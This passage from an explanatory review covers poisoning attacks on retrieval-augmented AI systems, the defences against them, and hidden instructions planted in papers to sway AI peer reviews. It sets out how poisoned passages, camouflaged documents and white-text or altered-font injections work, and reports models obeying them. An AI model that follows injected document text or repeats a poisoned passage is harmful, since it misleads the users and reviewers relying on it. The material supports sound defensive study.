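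| Model | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | Injected instruction | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67 | 85 | 49 | 77 | 90 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53 | 79 | 87 | 72 | 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 | 73 | 87 | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47 | 60 | 88 | 77 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 52 | 45 | 46 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54 | 63 | 94 | 84 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 38 | 55 | 79 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43 | 44 | 37 | 52 | 52 |

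DenialRAG was the most successful attack against Mistral-7B, the injected instruction against GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, and CorruptRAG against GPT-5.5. On the other four models, the two leading attacks were within two percentage points of each other, which is too small a difference to rank them when each figure is based on 300 questions. A company that tested GPT-5.5 only with DenialRAG would measure a success rate of 40 per cent and miss an attack that works 79 per cent of the time.

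Newer models were not reliably safer either. GPT-5.2 was more susceptible than the older GPT-4o to all five attacks. Overall, DenialRAG's average fell from 83.5 per cent on the first four models in the table, the cheaper ones, to about 53 per cent on the other four, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 76.5 to about 65 per cent. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a flat contradiction against what it learned in training but can't tell from memory whether a fact has recently changed. This explanation fits the GPT-5.5 results well, though they did not test it separately.

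The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparison, because different groups can get very different results for the same attack. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 85 per cent for the rewritten CorruptRAG, while Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 44 per cent. Zhang's group used a language model to judge the answers, and Zhurekbay's used a simple text match. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two methods gave 96 and 93 per cent when Zhang's group tried both on another set of answers.

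The choice of questions can't explain the gap either. Suppose that the system had originally got 30 per cent of the questions wrong, as Zou and colleagues' did, and that the attack had succeeded on every one of them. Removing those questions would lower the rate from 85 per cent only to

(85 − 30) / 70 ≈ 79 per cent

Most of the difference must therefore come from something else, perhaps the instructions given to the model, the wording of the passages, or a change in GPT-4o itself.

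### When the attacker doesn't know the question

In all these attacks, the attacker must know what the user will ask, but not the exact wording. When GPT-4 rephrased the target questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate with PaLM 2 fell from 97 to 87 per cent on Natural Questions, from 99 to 93 on HotpotQA and from 91 to 79 on MS-MARCO.

*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), first posted in December 2025, describes an attack that doesn't require knowing users' questions in advance. The attacker starts with a genuine document, such as a medical guideline, and chooses which facts to falsify. A language model then invents questions about the document from the viewpoint of six kinds of searcher, from novice to expert. It writes a false version of the document in the same style and works the invented questions into the prose. The attacker scores and revises the result over several rounds, using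 their own retriever and language model in place of the victim's. The researchers used the real users' questions only in the final test.

The team also used longer and more specialised documents than the earlier studies did: biomedical literature (BioASQ), financial reports (FinQA) and accounts of news events (TiEBe). They ran 1,000 trials on each collection, each time adding one false document and asking GPT-4o mini one real question.

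The published success rates for a single falsified fact, 78, 96 and 75 per cent, count only the trials in which the search found the false document. In the biomedical collection, the search found it in 757 of the 1,000 trials, and the model repeated the false claim in 593 of those, so the attack succeeded in 59.3 per cent of all trials. The table gives this overall rate, in per cent, for each collection. PoisonedRAG used the same invented questions in the single-fact tests.

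| Attack | BioASQ | FinQA | TiEBe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE, one fact | 59.3 | 95.5 | 74.8 |
| PoisonedRAG, one fact | 39.2 | 83.3 | 54.3 |
| MIRAGE, many facts | 18.8 | 17.3 | 15.7 |
| PoisonedRAG, many facts | 8.5 | 16.8 | 11.8 |

MIRAGE clearly outperforms other attacks when the attacker wants to falsify one fact. Success rates are much lower when a single document has to mislead people about everything it covers, partly because the invented questions then pull the document's embedding in many directions.

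The overall rate also changes the picture of what a larger k does. As k rose from 5 to 20 in the biomedical collection, the published rate for one fact fell from 78 to 63 per cent, which Chen and colleagues attribute to dilution by genuine documents. Over the same range, however, the search found the false document more often, in 95 per cent of trials instead of 76. The two effects cancel almost exactly:

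k = 5: 0.757 × 0.783 ≈ 59.3 per cent
k = 10: 0.859 × 0.681 ≈ 58.5 per cent
k = 20: 0.951 × 0.628 ≈ 59.7 per cent

In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the attacker knew the question and the poisoned passages were nearly always in the top five, so a larger k mainly added clean passages that competed with them. An attacker who has to guess the question gains something from a larger k, because a poisoned passage that ranks twelfth, for example, reaches the model if k is at least 12.

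### A false claim in five pieces

A persuasive false passage may still look suspicious to someone who opens it. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) spreads one false claim over five documents of about 120 words each, none of which contains the right answer. By default, only 19 to 29 words in each document support the claim. One document stresses details that make the claim plausible, and another connects the question to related ideas. A third blurs the difference between the right and wrong answers, a fourth presents the claim as background knowledge, and the last states it briefly.

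The team tested 108 combinations of question set, search method, k, number of stores and language model, and used a regression to estimate how much each choice changed the success rate. Raising k from 2 to 5 added 7.6 percentage points, since more of the pieces could then reach the model together. This does not contradict Zou and colleagues' finding that success falls once k exceeds the number of poisoned documents, because k never exceeded that number, which was five here. Using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b instead of Meta's Llama 4 Scout added 8.8 points, partly because gpt-oss-120b less often declined to answer.

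Some set-ups searched two stores, the second a copy of the first. A clean second store lowered the attack's success rate by 8.4 points because it supplied more genuine passages. Poisoning that store too raised the rate by 11.0 points, to slightly above the rate with a single poisoned store. A backup copy that takes in the same uploads therefore offers no protection.

Pereira and colleagues also devised a score for how openly a document promotes the false claim. Most of the text in the five-piece attack scored as normal, while far more of the text from an earlier, more direct attack was flagged. The comparison is partly circular because the score gives most weight to sentences that state the claim, and the five-piece attack is designed to contain few of them. Still, a reviewer who checks documents one at a time would probably find little to object to in most of the five documents.

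### How realistic the tests are

Most of these experiments use questions with one short answer, such as the number of episodes in a television season. These are easy to score, but people also ask document stores for summaries and comparisons. MIRAGE's low rates for many facts suggest that falsifying a whole summary would be difficult. However, a wrong exit fee alone would badly mislead the manager at Harrow Foods.

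CorruptRAG and DenialRAG also require the attacker to know the right answer, but people with a reason to falsify a document often know it. Delmont, for example, knows exactly what Harrow would have to pay.

Testing these attacks on public facts may make them look weaker than they would be in a company. A language model has probably learned the answers to many of the test questions in training, which gives it some basis for rejecting a false passage. Its training data would not include whether Harrow and Delmont waived a fee last spring, so a false memo about the waiver would contradict nothing the model learned in training. The lower attack success rates for stronger models may therefore not carry over to private documents.

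The most important assumption is that the attacker can write to the store. Zou and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate for well-timed Wikipedia edits, but a real attacker would probably achieve much less. An editor would probably also remove a paragraph that opens with a search query. Zou and colleagues added finished passages to their own copy of the store, whereas a real system splits documents into passages and might separate the query from the false answer.

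Chen and colleagues came closer to real conditions with a case study on live models. They published false content on a web domain they controlled and took it offline afterwards. To get a passage into a company's document store, an attacker needs permission to upload files or an employee who will save an attachment. A supplier like Delmont routinely sends attachments, and some companies file them in the store automatically.

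## Defending a document store: RobustRAG and methods that detect poisoned passages

A company that files its suppliers' attachments automatically can't keep every false passage out of its document store, but it can limit how much a false passage affects an answer, or try to find and remove it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a defence that takes the first approach. It assumes some retrieved passages may be false and prevents a small number of them from deciding the answer.

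### One answer from each passage

An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a false passage can affect how the model treats the others. CorruptRAG can exploit this with a passage that labels the others outdated. RobustRAG normally shows the model one passage at a time. With ten passages, the model answers the question ten times, replying "I don't know" whenever the passage doesn't help. The software then combines the answers. A false passage can still corrupt the answer drawn from it, but it can't affect the other nine.

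For multiple-choice questions, the software simply takes a vote. Suppose that the right answer has n₁ votes before an attack, the runner-up has n₂, and the attacker controls m of the passages. The worst the attacker can do is turn m votes for the right answer into votes for the runner-up. The right answer then has n₁ − m votes and the runner-up has n₂ + m, so the right answer still wins if

n₁ − m > n₂ + m, or n₁ − n₂ > 2m

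Say that seven of ten passages support the right answer, one supports a wrong answer, and two give no answer. The lead is six votes:

m = 2: 7 − 2 = 5 votes against 1 + 2 = 3, so the answer is safe
m = 3: 7 − 3 = 4 votes against 1 + 3 = 4, a possible tie

Xiang and colleagues state the condition slightly differently for an attacker who can only add passages. Adding m passages pushes the m lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten, and the right answer is safe if it leads by more than m votes among the remaining passages. In the example, if the two passages without an answer ranked last, three false passages would push out those two and one vote for the right answer, which would still win by six votes to four. The 2m rule is stricter because it also covers an attacker who can change any of the ten passages.

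RobustRAG's guarantee holds whatever the false passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, because the derivation doesn't depend on the passages' wording. But it guarantees only that the attack won't change the winning answer. If the genuine passages already lead the model to a wrong answer, the guarantee applies to that answer too.

### Answers in free text

Votes are harder to count when the model answers in its own words, since "1874" and "It opened in 1874" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards keywords that appear in few answers. The model then answers from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. Each answer adds at most one to a keyword's count, so repetition within a false passage doesn't raise the count further. Another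 version, better suited to long answers, adds up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next token after reading each passage, so a single passage can add at most 1 to a token's total.

To calculate the guarantee for the keyword version, the software works out which keywords an attacker could add to or keep off the list, then generates an answer for every possible list. It certifies a question only if all these answers are right. Xiang and colleagues certified 38 per cent of short-answer questions from the RealtimeQA set for the model Mistral-7B, with one false passage among ten. Under an actual PoisonedRAG attack, the defended model answered 72 per cent correctly. The certified figure is lower because it allows for the worst possible attack. The defence cut the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 80 per cent to 15 per cent.

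Without an attack, the defended system had an accuracy of 71 per cent on these questions, compared with 69 per cent for an ordinary system. It took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long to answer across the tasks that the researchers timed.

### Where voting fails

PoisonedRAG adds five passages per question, and many systems read only five. If all five are false, no method of counting votes can recover the right answer, because no passage supports it. In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, certified accuracy fell to zero once five of the ten passages were false. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested a keyword defence adapted from RobustRAG on a system that reads five passages. The model endorsed the attacker's answer to 38 per cent of HotpotQA questions with one poisoned passage and 71 per cent with five. These figures exclude answers that the judging language model found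 unclear.

Separating the passages also makes it harder to answer a question that needs several of them together. Suppose Harrow's contract sets the exit fee at £400,000, an amendment halves it after three years, and a letter gives the start date. None of these documents alone tells the manager what leaving would cost now. A false memo that gives the fee as zero answers the question by itself, so its answer may get the only clear vote.

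The threshold for keywords can make this worse. By default, for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least

μ = min(0.2 × n, 3)

answers, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword needs two mentions. If five or fewer do, one mention is enough, and a single false passage can put its answer on the list.

Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and they suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones. RobustRAG can also give the model passages in small groups, but then one false passage can spoil its whole group, and groups of three would reduce ten passages to only four votes.

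The DenialRAG experiments are consistent with this weakness. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested six models with RobustRAG, and DenialRAG's single passage succeeded on average 31 per cent of the time on HotpotQA's multi-article questions, 14 per cent on Natural Questions and 10 per cent on MS-MARCO. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that one CorruptRAG passage succeeded against RobustRAG 74 per cent of the time on HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They attribute RobustRAG's failures against PoisonedRAG and their own attack to poisoned passages being in the majority, but that can't explain the success of a single passage.

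### Filters that look for odd text

A filter is meant to remove poisoned passages before the model reads them. The simplest measure for detecting them is perplexity, which is high for unnatural text. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that a perplexity filter missed all of PoisonedRAG's original passages for Natural Questions, probably because a language model had written them in fluent prose. The same filter caught 94 per cent of the passages the researchers generated from a template for a medical store.

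Other filters did much better on the original passages, partly because each poisoned passage began with a copy of the target question, which genuine documents rarely contain. Kumar and Sahaym deleted only that copy and reran the filters. They also tried a crude check that looks only for a copy of the question. The table shows the percentage of poisoned passages each method missed and the percentage of clean passages it wrongly removed.

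| Method | Missed, with question | Missed, without question | Clean removed, with question | Clean removed, without question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for a copy of the question | 0 | 88 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Perplexity | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RAGuard | 19 | 76 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| RAGDefender | 5 | 17 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0 | 7 | 14.9 | 15.3 |
| Contradiction check | 94 | 87 | 45.8 | 38.8 |

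With the question in place, the crude check did at least as well as every published method. A high detection rate on PoisonedRAG is therefore weak evidence that a filter can detect anything else. RAGuard, which compares the perplexity of a passage's two halves and measures the passage's similarity to the question, lost most of its ability to detect the attack.

Deleting the question from the passages did little to weaken the attack, since the search still found 93 per cent of them. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the search found only about half of the passages without the question. However, Kumar and Sahaym's store was about 110 times smaller, and their system retrieved ten passages instead of five. Leaving the question out would probably weaken the attack more in a large store.

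Kumar and Sahaym also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used poisoned passages that contained the question, and 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold they used, and a detection rate means little without one. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which describes a later defence based on agreement among passages, raises the more basic problem that a filter that examines only the wording relies on something the attacker controls.

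### Comparing the passages with each other

Some defences compare the retrieved passages with one another. TrustRAG groups them by their embeddings and removes unusually tight groups, since passages written for the same question tend to resemble each other. A second stage checks the remaining passages against the model's own knowledge. Grouping helps less when the attacker adds only one passage. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, Jung and colleagues found that one CorruptRAG passage succeeded against TrustRAG 30 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for ten passages.

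Detectors that use retrieval scores have the opposite weakness and do worse against several poisoned passages than against one. In the lighthouse example, a single poisoned passage would stand out because it scores 0.93 and the best genuine passage scores 0.81. Five would fill all the top places, so there would be no such gap among them. Dahal and Xiong set such a detector to a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent. On HotpotQA, it caught 59 of the 60 answers containing the attacker's claim when there was one poisoned passage, but none of 96 when there were five. On Natural Questions, it caught 32 of 64 with one poisoned passage and one of 92 with five. Combining this detector with TrustRAG might cover both cases, but the system would then have the false alarms of both.

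The contradiction check in the table, based on a defence called ReliabilityRAG, keeps the largest set of passages that do not contradict each other. It probably did so badly because the five poisoned passages for each question all agreed.

### Reading the model's activations

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) instead detects poisoning from the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes a prompt. The method takes the activations from every layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. The researchers collected examples of correct answers based on clean passages and of wrong answers caused by an attack, then trained a small neural network to place examples of the same kind close together. RevPRAG gives each new answer the label of the nearest stored example.

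Across five models and three question sets, RevPRAG caught between 97.0 and 99.9 per cent of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged between 0.1 and 7.0 per cent of the correct ones. It worked about equally well with one to five poisoned passages, unlike the detector based on retrieval scores. With Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA, it caught 97.3 per cent and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent. A classifier that examined only the retrieved text did nearly as well, catching 95.6 per cent and wrongly flagging 1.8 per cent, so the poison in this test may have been fairly easy to recognise from its wording.

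Even these error rates would produce many false warnings in ordinary use. If an attack affected 100 of 100,000 answers, the HotpotQA rates would give about 97 real warnings and 1,700 false ones. The tests also included only correct answers and answers from successful attacks, so they don't show how RevPRAG would label an ordinary mistake based on genuine passages.

RevPRAG requires access to the model's internals. A company that rents a model through an online service usually lacks that access, though the provider could run RevPRAG. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might adapt to the method but did not test this.

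### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

A warning about one answer does not remove the false passages from the store, so they can still mislead the next person who asks. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, a system that starts from a question and the wrong answer it received. Checking the whole store would take a lot of computation and wrongly flag many genuine texts, so the system retrieves the passages most likely to have caused the error and identifies the ones responsible. It then searches again without them and repeats the process until the top results contain no poisoned text.

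The repeated searches matter because poisoned passages can substitute for each other. Dahal and Xiong added five poisoned passages per question to a Natural Questions store and recorded 92 answers containing the attacker's claim. In 91 of these cases, at least one of the passages could produce the claim alone. An administrator who deleted one false memo about Harrow's exit fee but left four similar ones might see no change in the answer.

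*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) describes RAGOrigin, which also begins by narrowing the store to candidate texts. It then scores each text by how responsible it is for the wrong answer. Because attacks differ, it sets the cut-off between poisoned and genuine texts separately for each case. It doesn't assume that the wrong answer matches the attacker's chosen wording, because a model may express the same falsehood in different ways.

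The published tests of both systems may make tracing look easier than it is. According to Kumar and Sahaym, both sets of tests used poisoned texts that contained the target question. In RAGOrigin's data, they found the question in all 500 PoisonedRAG texts they checked and in none of 9,500 clean ones. Both systems also need someone to notice the wrong answer first, which Harrow's manager might not do until Delmont sent the bill.

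### Defended systems against newer attacks

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences against single-passage attacks. Besides TrustRAG and RobustRAG, they used Paraphrase, which rewords the question before the search; InstructRAG, which tells the model to be sceptical; and AstuteRAG, which has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge. The table shows DenialRAG's average success rates, in per cent, across the three question sets.

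| Model | No defence | Paraphrase | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90 | 81 | 87 | 56 | 24 | 79 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 86 | 78 | 79 | 51 | 26 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85 | 76 | 48 | 49 | 17 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74 | 61 | 20 | 41 | 14 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 60 | 22 | 41 | 20 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52 | 46 | 23 | 26 | 7 | 51 |

RobustRAG gave the most consistent protection. AstuteRAG protected GPT-5.2 better than RobustRAG did, but it barely helped DeepSeek-V4-flash. It also relies on what the model already knows, which is little help with private documents.

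Like the PoisonedRAG figures, these rates count answers that mention the false claim only to reject it. When Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, 60 of 100 answers contained the claim both with and without the defence. But when a language model classified the answers by whether they endorsed the claim, it counted 35 endorsements without the defence and 11 with it. By this measure, a simple instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61.

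Combining defences doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes checks when a document enters the store, when the search retrieves it and when the model writes its answer. Together they cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 79 to 1 per cent. But the paper reports a negative result against an attacker who adapts to the defence. Kumar and Sahaym list the paper among the studies in which filtering collapsed once the poisoned text no longer contained the question.

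Jung and colleagues designed the CamoDocs attack to evade such defences. It leaves out the question, mixes false statements with harmless text on the same subject, and changes some words so that the passages' embeddings spread out. A check for copies of the question kept the success rate of every older attack they tried below 12 per cent, but CamoDocs succeeded against it 77 per cent of the time with Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA. Across seven defences in this setting, CamoDocs had an average success rate of 63 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for PoisonedRAG. Its average was 62 per cent on GPT-5.4-mini and 55 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5.

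On MS-MARCO, however, CamoDocs averaged 25 per cent with Qwen3-8B, against PoisonedRAG's 45. Putting the question back raised its average to 50 per cent but made its passages easy to filter. The altered words also make the text read strangely, with an average perplexity of about 400 under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, even after a step to improve readability. The seven main defences did not include a perplexity filter, which might have caught many of these passages.

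### What strict filtering discards

TrustRAG was the strongest of the seven against CamoDocs, holding it to 23 per cent with Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA. To look for drawbacks to this protection, Jung and colleagues ran TrustRAG with Llama-3.1-8B on clean stores. They used HotpotQA and NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that a model can't answer from memory.

On NeoQA, TrustRAG discarded 91 per cent of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1 to 5.8 per cent. With no documents at all, the model scored 3.3 per cent. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG discarded only 13 per cent, and accuracy fell from 49.1 to 43.7 per cent. The second drop looks modest, but the model could already answer 37.2 per cent of these questions without any documents. The share of the benefit from searching that survived the filter was

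NeoQA: (5.8 − 3.3) / (29.1 − 3.3) ≈ 10 per cent
HotpotQA: (43.7 − 37.2) / (49.1 − 37.2) ≈ 55 per cent

Changing the threshold for a tight group never raised accuracy on NeoQA above 12.6 per cent. The share of clean passages lost also varies greatly between collections. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, TrustRAG's first stage removed 1.4 per cent of the clean passages retrieved from a medical store but 66.5 per cent of those from a financial one.

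A company's private files are closer to NeoQA than to HotpotQA, and they may also contain many near-copies. Successive drafts of Harrow's contract, for example, would be very similar, so a filter that removes tight groups of similar passages might discard them all.

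## Hidden instructions in papers sent for peer review

Defences that compare passages can't help someone who gives an AI system a single file. Peer reviewers, the researchers who assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, are often in this position. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers said they used AI tools for peer review, often against the rules. When a reviewer uploads a paper to a chatbot, the paper's authors have a chance to give the chatbot instructions directly.

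### The preprints of July 2025

In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions to AI tools in 17 papers on the preprint site arXiv. According to Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025), the lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. Most of the papers were in computer science. The instructions were one to three sentences long and asked for a positive review or told the AI not to mention weaknesses. The authors hid them in white text or extremely small type. Smithsonian magazine reported that one preprint had white text at the end of the abstract and another had it in the results section.

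Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 preprints with hidden instructions and sorted the instructions into four types. Ten asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three outlined the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Several preprints used identical wording, which suggests that authors copied it from each other. The idea seems to have come from a tweet in November 2024 and a paper that December, according to the blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML*. Both were meant to expose the weakness rather than exploit it.

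Lin regards 18 as a minimum, because authors could add an instruction to a confidential submission and delete it before posting the paper publicly. The same searches found no hidden instructions on four other preprint sites, and a search of published papers found none either.

Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (November 2026) reported that a publisher had retracted a paper from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* over a hidden instruction. The authors confirmed adding it to a revised manuscript, in white one-point type in the data availability statement, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). Nick Brown, who investigates problems in research papers, found another hidden instruction by searching a preprint for the word "Ignore". It was inside a figure, in tiny letters the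 same colour as the graph, and did not appear in the journal version.

### From the text layer to the model

A PDF stores text as character codes, together with their font, size, colour and position. A PDF viewer uses all of this to draw the page, but software that extracts the text layer usually passes on only the characters. White text on a white page therefore reaches the model in the same form as black text.

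*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists other ways to hide text, such as placing it beyond the edge of the page, under an image, or in a layer that the viewer doesn't display. An altered font can also hide text. A font's table links character codes to shapes, so changing the table can make the page show a harmless copyright notice while the codes spell out an instruction.

Whether the model receives the hidden text depends on the software that opens the file. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) put an instruction into a paper in black, white and tiny type and checked which tools passed it to the model.

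| Type | ChatGPT | Gemini | PyMuPDF | Mistral OCR, from the PDF | Mistral OCR, from an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tiny | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Gemini's web service appeared to read an image of the page. Mistral OCR returned the white text when given the PDF but not when given an image, so a product with "OCR" in its name may still rely on the PDF's text layer.

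### What the instructions did to AI reviews

The wording in the preprints had little effect in an early test. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) added one of the instructions to two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each version. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. Two papers are too few for a firm conclusion, and such high ratings left little room for a rise. The team's own, more elaborate instructions generally succeeded on 26 rejected papers.

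Keuper ran a much larger experiment, with ten models and 1,000 papers submitted in 2024 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Human reviewers had rated 43 per cent of the papers favourably. GPT-5-mini rated 54 per cent favourably without a hidden instruction, 100 per cent with one that praised the paper, and none with one that disparaged it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 94, 100 and 0 per cent. The disparaging instruction is better evidence of control, because Gemini rated nearly every paper favourably even without an instruction.

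Three open models hardly reacted to the hidden instructions, but in 56 to 70 per cent of cases they gave ratings that don't exist on ICLR's scale. Keuper suggests that models that follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate. In this experiment, the hidden instruction came directly before the paper's extracted text, which may have strengthened the effect because a model could mistake the instruction for part of the reviewer's request.

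*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also tested GPT-5-mini, on 1,441 papers. A general instruction to be positive raised ratings only modestly, while instructions aimed at a specific part of the review were more effective. The request for a review told the model to scrutinise weaknesses and gave it an example paper for each possible rating. Lin found that hidden text had no effect when the reviewer asked for a critical review, so a careful request seems to offer some protection.

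In a study of simulated medical reviews published in *JAMA Network Open*, stricter prompts did not consistently stop hidden instructions from manipulating the AI models, Tomorrow's Publisher reports. Under some conditions, the models went from recommending acceptance for no papers to recommending it for nearly all, and they became worse at finding scientific flaws.

A model that recognises a hidden instruction can still miss a variation of it. In a single informal trial, Dutch journalists gave ChatGPT one of the known preprints, and it called the hidden text an integrity violation. After they reworded the instruction slightly, it recommended a "strong accept", according to Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*.

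### Models released in 2026

The simple form of hidden instruction still works on some 2026 models but rarely works on others. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences. They put one short instruction at the start of each paper and hid it with an altered font. The table shows the results, in per cent, for seven of the models on the most recent papers, which are from ICLR 2025.

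| Model | Released | Papers rated below 8 without the instruction | Of these, rated higher with it | Of these, raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 59.7 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 80.5 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 13.3 | 74.3 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 9.4 | 35.7 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 96.0 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
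| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 100.0 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 13.8 | 75.6 | 63.4 |

Google's newest model in the test was as easy to manipulate as its predecessor. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly ignored the instruction. The small rises in the ratings they gave may be due to chance, because any change to the input can shift a rating and the published measures count only shifts in the author's favour.

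The high rates for Gemini apply to few papers, because it is a generous reviewer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had already given 86 per cent of the papers at least 8, so the share of all papers that the instruction lifted to that level was

0.138 × 0.634 ≈ 0.087, or about 9 per cent

The results also depended on which papers were tested. GPT-4o-mini raised 94 per cent of its low-rated papers from NeurIPS 2022, another large machine learning conference, to 8 or more, compared with 26 per cent of those from ICLR 2025. The reviewer's software matters too, because Gemini's web service did not pass on white or tiny text in Keuper's 2025 test. A reviewer who used it might have been unaffected by the trick found in the preprints.

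### A trap for lazy reviewers

A Waseda professor who co-wrote one of the preprints told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences ban AI reviews, so on this view the text affects only people who break the rules. A KAIST professor whose paper contained similar text called it inappropriate and said the authors would withdraw the paper.

Lin replies that a real trap would expose the use of AI without helping the author, for example by telling the AI to review a different paper. All 18 preprints instead contained instructions to treat the paper favourably. These instructions would also have made poor traps, since a glowing review doesn't prove that an AI wrote it.

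One author, quoted by Philosophy News, objected that a reviewer would notice the effect of an absurd instruction and work around it. But a hidden instruction can ask for something less noticeable. Murray found a preprint whose hidden text asked AI reviewers to include a particular two-word phrase that its authors could recognise.

In July 2025, Lin called the practice research misconduct and took the wording as a sign of intent to manipulate. In the final version of the commentary, published in July 2026, Lin calls it a "questionable research practice" and leaves intent open, since some authors may have copied the text naively. ICLR classified hidden instructions as misconduct for 2026, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) listed prompt injection among the abuses covered by its rules on cascading desk rejections, in which organisers reject papers without review. Hidden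 text in court filings has also led to legal sanctions.

### Conferences hide text too

ICML itself used hidden text in 2026 to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that the organisers compiled 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in the review. The number of possible pairs is

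170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

so a reviewer was very unlikely to use the right pair by accident. The organisers put the probability of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged review.

They caught and deleted 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1 per cent of all reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of submissions, because the person reviewing other papers in return for the submission had broken the ban.

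Agarwal and colleagues say the method catches only careless reviewers, who upload the PDF and copy the answer. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. Models may accept a request to include a harmless phrase more readily than a demand for praise because the phrase doesn't conflict with an honest review.

Many other reviewers probably escaped detection. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports an anonymous survey in which 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Some of that use would not have put the phrases in the review, for instance if the reviewer never uploaded the paper. The organisers also randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to stricter or looser rules on language model use, but this had almost no effect on scores or decisions.

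NeurIPS also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions, and some reviewers objected publicly. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover argues that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Auer saw the instruction in one paper after converting its PDF to Word, blamed the authors and initially rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers tell reviewers who report the text not to penalise the authors, but reviewers who don't report it may still penalise them.

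Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and called it a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Repeating an instruction makes it easier to recognise. A human could easily write one of the telltale phrases, "The claims of the paper", so it would be weak evidence alone. The organisers declined to discuss the details. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support".

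The method relies on the same weakness that dishonest authors exploit. If developers train models to ignore all instructions inside documents, the organisers' traps will stop working too.

### Comparing the page with its text layer

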